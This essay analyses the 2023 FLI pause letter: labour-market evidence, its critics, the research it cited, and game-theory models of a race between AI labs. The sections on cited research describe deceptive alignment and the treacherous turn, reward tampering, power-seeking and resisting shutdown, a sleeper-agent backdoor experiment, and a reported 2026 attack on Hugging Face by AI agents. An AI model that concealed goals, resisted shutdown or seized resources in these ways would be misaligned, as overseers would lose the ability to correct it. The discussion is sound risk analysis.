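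The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) summarises similar evidence on pay from the economist Joshua Mask. He found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earned less than others, but found no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

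Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data and found that it reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They add that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs by November 2022, and have since dropped far below it. One team measures hiring from payrolls and the other from online profiles and advertisements, and their disagreement is unresolved. Lambert and Schindler do not claim that AI has had no strong effect on work, since their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. AI may have begun to close off some entry-level jobs, but neither dataset shows anything like the automation of all work.

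Even if AI caused much of the gap, a pause would probably not have prevented it. The hiring gap opened after 2022, when the available models were ones FLI would have left on sale. The overall shortfall has since widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Better models could explain this, but so could firms slowly learning to use the older ones. Developers never stopped, so nobody can observe a labour market in which GPT-4 remained the best model. A six-month halt would probably have delayed the effects of later models by about six months. Only a far longer halt would prevent the extreme outcome, and FLI wrote "at least" six months but did not ask for one that long.

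### Unelected tech leaders

FLI's third reason is that a few companies choose which systems to build and when to release them, and everyone else lives with the results without a vote. This would be objectionable even if the results were good.

FLI's proposal would have changed little about who makes the decisions. FLI appealed first to the labs, so the same unelected leaders would have decided whether to pause. They would then have written the safety protocols with independent experts, who are also unelected. Only the fallback, a government moratorium, would have given the decision to people who answer to voters. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies, including some that employed signatories, time to catch up. If so, the pause would have shifted power between technology companies without reducing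 the industry's overall power.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which FLI had cited. They replied to the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with FLI that tech leaders should not make these decisions, and argued that academics should not either, because most of them depend on money from Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants who face automated border controls, artists, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. They also objected to FLI's talk of helping society "adapt", arguing that the race to build larger models results from companies' pursuit of profit and that regulation can change it.

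In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) similarly argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Research on persuasion suggests one such risk. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political campaign could buy the most persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A halt to training would not remove that power, because suppliers of existing models already have it.

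Several measures in *Policymaking in the Pause* suit the problem better. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended national agencies that could demand impact assessments and enforce the law against companies. It also recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, who would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Finally, it wanted governments to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power. That would give a public body some influence before a large training run begins, which comes close to addressing the complaint about unelected tech leaders. FLI's recommendations did not depend on the labs agreeing to pause.

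### The charge of hype and distraction

Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that, for each of FLI's questions, the letter presents a "speculative, futuristic risk" and ignores the version that is already hurting people. They called this "criti-hype", criticism that advertises its target by treating it as more powerful than it is. They argued that it would help companies by making them look like "creators of otherworldly tools" and giving them a respectable excuse to keep their models secret.

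Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that FLI was wrong to borrow its remedy from nuclear weapons control. Governments can contain nuclear weapons partly because the weapons are so expensive to build. Language models were far cheaper, their cost was falling, and the knowledge of how to make them was widespread. One model in the class of GPT-3, two generations before GPT-4, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred the approach of product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

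Gebru and her co-authors are harsher in the DAIR statement, accusing FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" in the service of longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that talk of "digital minds" is itself harmful because it encourages people to trust a system's output uncritically and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, complained in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that hypothetical risks distract from the regulation and enforcement needed now.

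In reply to critics, the Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning", and listed laws against them that it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". This is correct but does not fully answer the critics, who were mostly complaining about attention and political effort. These are limited, so one worry can crowd out another even when both are justified. Narayanan, whom Techdirt quotes, accepted that the institute's long-term concerns were valid but objected to people repeatedly using them to divert attention.

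Neither side measured whether crowding out occurred, but the overlap between their demands makes it less likely that the letter itself did much harm of this kind. Both wanted watermarks. FLI also asked for audits and liability, and DAIR wanted builders to be accountable for what their products generate. The DAIR statement's claim that FLI addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since watermarks are a remedy for synthetic media, one of the harms DAIR raised.

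The charge of hype has become harder to sustain. In 2023 it was reasonable to reply that passing a bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's work. In 2026, however, AI systems were directly compared with skilled people at real tasks, out-arguing champion debaters and raising more money than professional canvassers. Kapoor and Narayanan's broader position does not require AI to be weak. In an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and deny that calling it "normal" understates its impact. They reject treating it as a separate species.

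### Whether these reasons can justify a pause alone

Even if AI systems were certain to stay under their owners' control, FLI could argue that propaganda and job losses get worse as models improve, that governments act slowly, and that a pause would give them time to catch up. This argument has some force, but it supports slowing down in general and gives no particular reason to stop at GPT-4. Other remedies, such as labelling rules, liability for errors and help for young people looking for work, apply to old and new models alike. Governments usually deal with such harms after a product is on the market, because they can correct their mistakes.

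The complaint about unelected leaders looks like a stronger reason to pause, since it is natural to wait for someone with the authority to decide, but it seems to depend largely on the danger of losing control. Societies routinely let unelected executives make consequential decisions within the law. A training run would need public consent in advance only if it could lead to something very large and hard to undo. Among the dangers in the letter, loss of control fits that description best. The automation of all jobs also fits, but a society in which AI does all the work is close to the one in which people have become "obsolete", so it is hardly an independent reason.

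Propaganda, modest job losses and unaccountable companies therefore add something to the case for a pause, but without the danger of losing control, they are not enough to justify FLI's specific request. They mainly gave more people a reason to support it. But Kapoor, Narayanan, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell and Myers West cared about misinformation, workers and corporate power at least as much as FLI did, and none of them thought a pause in training was the answer.

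## The research cited in the footnotes

FLI claimed in the letter's first sentence that "extensive research" shows AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, and cited twelve works in a footnote. In a second footnote, it cited two press articles in which the heads of leading labs acknowledge risks. In a third, it cited two papers for the claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". FLI did not explain in the letter what these works argue or how they relate to each other.

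Eight of the twelve cited works deal at least partly with people losing control of AI. Four are books: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* (2017) by Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by Russell, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the writer Brian Christian. The other four are papers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns from rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) examines what goals current training methods might give an AGI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies ideas from industrial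 safety to AI.

The remaining four papers are about other dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how existing AI could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, more likely. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) examine the harms of ever-larger language models. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much work such models could affect.

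| Work | Threat model | Sudden or gradual | Recommends a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Language models repeat biases, use much energy and mislead people with fluent text | Gradual, already under way | No, but advises research that does not depend on ever-larger models |
| Bostrom | A superintelligent system with the wrong goals seizes power | Probably sudden | No |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Existing AI shifts power and corrupts information, which raises other existential risks | Gradual, though the final catastrophe could be sudden | No |
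| Carlsmith | Misaligned systems seek power and disempower humanity | Either | No; leaves remedies aside |
| Christian | Systems learn something other than what their designers meant | Mostly gradual | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | An agent takes control of its own reward and defends it against people | Speed left open | No, though two of the authors suggested holding off on very capable agents of this kind |
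| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models change or take over tasks at work | Gradual; no timeline | No |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Eight hazards, from AI weapons to power-seeking | Both | No |
| Ngo and colleagues | An AGI learns misaligned goals, hides them and seeks power | Either | No; calls for research |
| Russell | Machines pursue fixed objectives that leave out what people care about | Either | No; wants a different design |
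| Tegmark | A superintelligent system, or the people who own it, takes over | Both | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 21 risks, including discrimination, misinformation and misuse | Gradual, partly under way | No |

None of the twelve recommends a general halt to AI development, so the pause was FLI's own conclusion.

### How a system could acquire the wrong goal

Russell starts *Human Compatible* from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the most effective way to achieve it. But nobody can list everything they care about. In one of his examples, a machine whose only objective is a quick cure for cancer gives tumours to the whole population so that it can run more trials. A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist its operator, because a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched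 it off.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure what people want. He imagines a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, it has a 60% chance of going ahead with a plan worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot therefore does best by letting her switch it off. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain what she wants, or if she often misjudges her own interests.

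This diagnosis does not fit GPT-4 exactly. OpenAI trained it to predict text and then to produce answers that people preferred, rather than giving it an objective in the world, such as curing cancer. The question for such a system is what goal, if any, it learns from training.

Cohen and colleagues consider agents that act, observe a reward and work out which actions will bring more. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates their argument with an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smiling human. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen: making people smile brings the reward, or the image in the camera does. A very capable agent would have reason to test the second, perhaps by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If that brought the reward, the agent would no longer need to make people smile.

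The danger is that the agent would then have to protect its camera from anyone who might remove the photograph, and it could always use more energy to make the protection slightly more secure. It would eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter suggested that we might want to hold off on making such agents "too flexible and effective". This is the closest the writing around the twelve works comes to proposing a halt, but it concerns one type of agent, not every model larger than GPT-4. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues later proposed mandatory reporting and controls on producing agents that plan over long periods. Their co-authors included Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who all signed the pause letter.

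Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs "a few assumptions". An interview with Cohen, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, covers the main objection, that a trained system may not aim at reward at all. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, but the system may come to value the behaviour itself, just as a dog that learns to fetch for treats may end up simply liking to fetch.

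Ngo and colleagues accept that a system may learn goals other than reward, and argue that these could be just as bad. They assume that developers will pre-train a large model and refine it with human feedback, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They think such training favours whatever goals are associated with high reward, and that these might be the wrong goals for three reasons. Evaluators may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as rewarding convincing falsehoods. The system may learn goals tied to the reward mechanism itself, as Cohen and colleagues fear. Finally, a goal may have accompanied reward by coincidence, as in the experiment where the coin was always in the same place. In a similar test, an agent that had learned to open boxes with scarce keys kept collecting keys when they outnumbered the boxes.

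Such a mistake is harmless in a toy world but could be dangerous if a capable system applied its goal far more widely. Ngo and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A misaligned goal might carry over to situations outside training in the same way.

Almost any ambitious goal would give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, an idea that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. In support, Ngo and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that, in many environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to high-power states. A state's power is defined as its average value across a wide range of goals. The result is only suggestive, because developers do not choose what to reward at random.

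### Concealment and speed

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI with the wrong goal might behave well in tests, so its developers would not see that it needed correcting. While it was weak, it would have good reason to cooperate, because they could still shut it down. Once it was strong enough to overcome them, it would stop cooperating, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of what a system will do when it is stronger.

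Ngo and colleagues explain how training could produce this pattern. A system with long-term aims of its own would have reason to earn high reward, because people would then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training would be less likely to change its goals. It would therefore behave well throughout training, which would reinforce the hidden aims behind that behavior. To do this deliberately, the system would have to know it was in training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims, lists this kind of awareness as a precondition.

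FLI cited "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" under Ngo's name alone, and later revisions of the paper added tests of GPT-4. A March 2023 version of the model correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about itself, including its architecture and training. It also judged perfectly whether news articles could have been part of its pre-training data. These results show that GPT-4 had some of the knowledge it would need to tell training from use, but not that it had any hidden aims. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which models behaved well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment is evidence that such deception is hard to remove, not that it arises by itself.

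Bostrom also thought that people might have very little time to react. He expressed the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, and thought any takeoff would probably be explosive. The leading project might then gain enough power to dominate the world.

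The weak point in the argument for runaway self-improvement is that improvements may get harder to find as quickly as the AI gets better at finding them. Carlsmith notes that such feedback loops can peter out. He distinguishes five ideas that people often conflate, including a fast takeoff, a takeoff that leaves one actor far ahead, and an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks serious risks could arise without any of them. Ngo and colleagues report that many researchers worry more about a gradual erosion of control, in which millions or billions of copies of AI make more and more of society's decisions.

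Carlsmith and Bostrom also disagree about how much warning people would get. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak systems lie, break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that description well. Bostrom's reasoning, however, implies that developers would mainly catch the systems too weak to hide their intentions. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. He adds that after a warning, developers may correct the behaviour they saw without changing the underlying goal.

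Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story in which a company secretly builds a superintelligent AI, uses it to make money and influence the media, and ends up running the world while the AI follows its instructions. The story involves no misalignment, so it supports a worry about who owns AI at least as well as a worry about losing control of it. Later in the book, he considers AIs that break free and a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant.

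### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

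1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
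6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022, before FLI cited him, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but small changes to them can produce such an increase. Doubling the third figure to 80% would be enough by itself.

The third and fifth premises lower the total the most. Carlsmith was unsure about the third partly because ordinary testing should catch many dangerous systems, and companies would have commercial and legal reasons not to deploy them. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control. He also thought serious failures might prompt recalls, new laws or even global bans. Nothing so far, including the 2026 attack, comes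 close to the damage in the fourth premise.

He did not claim much precision. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected" for being worried about them.

A common objection to this method is that dividing any argument into enough uncertain steps will make its conclusion look unlikely. Carlsmith checked for this by restating the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that he was already used to his first numbers, so the check is weak. His original six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe, so their product is a lower bound even on his own view.

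Even a 5% chance of permanently losing control would be alarming, so the exact figure is not very important for FLI's purposes. But the estimate covers almost fifty years, and Carlsmith thought there was a 35% chance that the systems it concerns would not be feasible by 2070. He deliberately left aside what anyone should do about the risk, so he gives no reason to stop at GPT-4 or any other point.

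### Works about other dangers

Bender and colleagues argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, reproduce the views that dominate their training text, and mislead readers who mistake fluency for understanding. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They advised researchers to consider these problems first, choose and document their data carefully, and look for approaches that do not require ever-larger models. This advice resembles FLI's call to step back from the race to ever-larger models, but the reason for it is almost the opposite, because Bender and colleagues worried that people would overestimate the models.

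Weidinger and colleagues discuss a wider range of similar risks. They attribute discrimination and toxic language largely to the choice of training text, which can include harmful language and overrepresent some groups. A model that works less well for certain groups can disadvantage them further. Other risks come from people who deliberately use a model to do harm. The paper, like Bender and colleagues', supports FLI's concern about "propaganda and untruth" even if AI stays under human control.

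For jobs, FLI relied on Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They used human judgement and GPT-4's to compare the tasks in each occupation with what language models can do. They concluded that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. "Affected" means that a model, or software built on it, could greatly reduce the time a task takes, not that the worker loses the job. They did not predict when any of this would happen. Their results are a good reason to expect disruption but provide little evidence about whether AI could automate away "all the jobs".

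Three works connect present harms with more extreme ones. One of them, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, uses the idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could also be a risk factor by feeding an arms race, spreading disinformation or strengthening companies against governments. In 2021, for instance, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. None of these effects requires AGI. They point out that much of the literature, including the books by Bostrom, Russell and Christian, starts from the problem of aligning far more advanced systems.

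Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight hazards that they call speculative. One is "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important functions to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. Another is "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation and manipulative AI make people less rational. The list therefore includes both FLI's worry about propaganda and its worry about becoming obsolete. They adapt a formula from safety engineering:

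risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk in the formula unlimited. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why the researchers take the danger seriously even though they describe existential risk from AI as "often thought low probability".

In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian treats biased software in criminal courts and a future misaligned AGI as versions of the same problem, in which a system learns something its designers did not intend. The book is mainly a history of how researchers discovered this problem and tried to solve it.

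### "Human-competitive at general tasks"

The third footnote supports a claim about AI in March 2023. One of its two sources, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, came out on 22 March, the date of the letter. Bubeck and his colleagues had access to an early, text-only version of GPT-4 and gave it unusual tasks it was unlikely to have seen before. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also tested it on programming, mathematics and guessing what people in a story were thinking. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of an AGI.

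Unfamiliar tasks are a sensible way to tell reasoning from memory. But Bubeck and colleagues chose the examples and judged many of the answers themselves, and they admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests because they lacked access to that version of the model. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. Bubeck and colleagues found GPT-4 weak at planning and largely incapable of learning from experience, both of which are part of the definition of intelligence they adopted.

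The other source is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which includes the model's exam results. In the same report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", a qualification that FLI left out. The best-known result was a score around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts how Eric Martínez soon challenged that result by comparing it with more representative groups of test takers. He put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers.

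*Caveat Lector* (2024) raises further doubts about GPT-4's bar exam result. Nobody had replicated it at that point, and OpenAI had disclosed so little about the training data that outsiders could not rule out that the model had seen similar questions.

FLI's wording is still partly defensible, because scoring at the 45th percentile among qualified lawyers is competitive with humans on that test. "General tasks" is harder to defend, because the evidence in 2023 supported only the narrower claim that GPT-4 matched many people on a wide range of written tests while failing at other things most adults can do. The premise has since become much easier to defend, as the 2026 persuasion experiments with champion debaters suggest. FLI was therefore early rather than simply wrong, though its two sources could not have established the premise at the time.

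### What the labs acknowledged

By August 2026 the second footnote was missing from the Future of Life Institute's web page, although its number remained in the text. The PDF that the institute made on 5 May 2023 still includes the footnote, which cites an ABC News article about Altman from 16 March 2023 and a Time article about Hassabis from 12 January. The ABC headline quotes Altman as "a little bit scared of this". In the interview he worried about disinformation and cyberattacks, but he described the technology as a tool under human control and was more concerned about which humans would control it. Hassabis urged developers to be careful with such a powerful technology and not to move fast and break things.

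Both men acknowledged risks, so the footnote supports what FLI wrote, but it gives much less support to the letter's question about losing control of civilisation. Acknowledging a risk also did not commit either of them to the pause FLI proposed. Altman criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI and did not mention a pause.

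### Whether the list supports the letter

The letter's first footnote is attached to a sentence about systems "with human-competitive intelligence". Several of the cited works do not support that sentence if it is read strictly. Bender and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues describe harms from models that need not be competitive with humans, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue explicitly that catastrophe does not depend on such abilities. The works on loss of control fit the sentence better, but most of them concern systems well beyond GPT-4. Ngo and colleagues, for example, assume a model that goes "far beyond" current capabilities.

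The stronger works help with a step that FLI left out, from developers being unable to control a model reliably to society losing control of itself. Carlsmith, Ngo and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues each describe how a capable system with the wrong goal could come to act against people on a scale they could not reverse. They rely mostly on argument, with small experiments as illustrations, and are open about how much they assume. Their work is enough to support FLI's claim that there is a risk, but not to show that the risk was close in 2023, and "shown by extensive research" suggests firmer findings than these researchers claimed.

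Some of the cited views contradict each other. Bender and colleagues deny that a language model understands anything, while Bubeck and colleagues saw signs of general intelligence in one. FLI could still cite both, because a model without understanding can produce propaganda and one with general intelligence might do worse. Similarly, the danger is much the same whether an AI pursues reward, as Cohen and colleagues suppose, or some other goal that it picked up in training. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that people should care about short-term and long-term AI risks together, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. The real conflict is over policy, because people who expect a treacherous turn can't wait for clear warnings before calling a halt, as those who expect such warnings can.

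The works on loss of control are also not fully independent of each other, because some of the writers had read and discussed each other's work. Carlsmith builds on Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, describes his analysis as closest to an earlier one by Ngo, and thanks Ngo for comments. Ngo and colleagues cite Bostrom, Russell, Carlsmith and Cohen. FLI also cited a book by Tegmark, who was its own president.

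The researchers cited in the letter were divided over it. Russell and Tegmark signed it, as did Michael Osborne, who wrote the reward paper with Cohen and Hutter, and Zachary Kenton of DeepMind, a co-author of Weidinger's paper. Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ngo are not listed in the PDF, but it shows only a sample of the signatories, so they did not necessarily refuse to sign. The four people who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* publicly opposed the letter, and Gebru complained that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" were among the harms their paper had warned about. Dori-Hacohen agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how FLI had used her work, which was about dangers that AI already posed while far short of human intelligence.

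## The race between AI labs

FLI wrote in the pause letter that AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably control. The sentence combines two claims: that no lab can end the race alone, because the others will carry on without it, and that people may be unable to control the systems however many labs build them.

The race between AI labs could be impossible to stop even if their systems were perfectly obedient. Shops often open on public holidays because their rivals do, even though the shops are under human control and every owner might prefer a day off. A race to build obedient AI might even be harder to stop, since the winner could be more confident of benefiting from it. Carelessness alone could also lead a lab with no rivals to build a system it could not control.

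The two claims can also conflict. A lab races because it expects to gain by winning, but it gains nothing from a system that it knows will ruin everyone. The Future of Life Institute made this point in its answers to critics, writing that nobody "wins" by launching super-powerful and potentially uncontrollable systems. Racing towards such systems therefore makes sense only if the labs think they can probably control them or would rather risk ruin than let a rival win.

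### Why two labs might race when both would rather pause

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both profit and safety, with Lab A's number first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a race between two labs, both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, because they get time for safety work and neither falls behind. A lab that races alone gains a lead but runs more risk. A lab does worst if it pauses while its rival races, because it loses customers and the danger remains.

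If Lab A knew that Lab B would pause, it would pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If it knew that Lab B would race, it would race, because 2 is better than 0. Usually it doesn't know, so let p be the probability it assigns to Lab B pausing. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. A lab that gives its rival a 60% chance of pausing will therefore race. Its rival may reason the same way, and then both get 2 when they could have had 4.

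A pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose that one racing lab is enough to spoil the pause, and that Lab A gives each of its five rivals an independent 90% chance of pausing. The chance that all five pause is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so Lab A races even though it trusts each of them.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each lab then does better by racing whatever the other does, and trust no longer helps, because a lab that is sure its rival will pause gets its highest payoff by racing. Only a penalty would then make the labs pause. With these numbers, a fine worth more than 2 on any lab that races would make pausing the better choice whatever the other lab does.

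The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requested a public, verifiable pause by all key actors and, separately, a government moratorium. The pause could succeed in a trust dilemma, where the labs need only reassurance. A moratorium with real penalties could also succeed where reassurance isn't enough. In its answers to critics, FLI assumed something like a trust dilemma. It believed that the labs "would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

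Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. Aguirre is a co-author of the paper, which has not been peer reviewed. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, for a state to prefer pausing. Both states pause if it is bad enough, while at lower severities a race may be the only stable outcome, a case they call "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between these lie the trust dilemma and a case in which the leader pauses but the state behind races to overtake it. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

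Roussel and colleagues write that FLI's letter described Preemption. That view is gloomier than the one FLI took in 2023, because under Preemption a promise to pause would not hold without enforcement. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% partly from surveys in which researchers judged various kinds of bad outcome, so their results are a better guide to what makes a race more likely than to how close states are to pausing.

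### *Racing to the Precipice*

The choice between pausing and racing leaves out how much safety a lab will give up to win, which worries many people more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

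A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × se/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

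s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if that figure is above 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
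| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to reduce its own safety until the team behind no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, reducing the lead from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.2.

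Disaster is less likely when rival teams are less hostile to each other. If their enmity, e, falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five teams falls from 60% to 20% when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and from 67% to 45% when all teams' capabilities are public.

Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than keeping it private when enmity is low and skill matters little.

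Nobody has measured μ or e for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. The modeled race is therefore out of control only in the sense that no team can stop it alone. If no amount of care could make the AI controllable, slowing the race would only delay the disaster, unless researchers used the time to find new methods.

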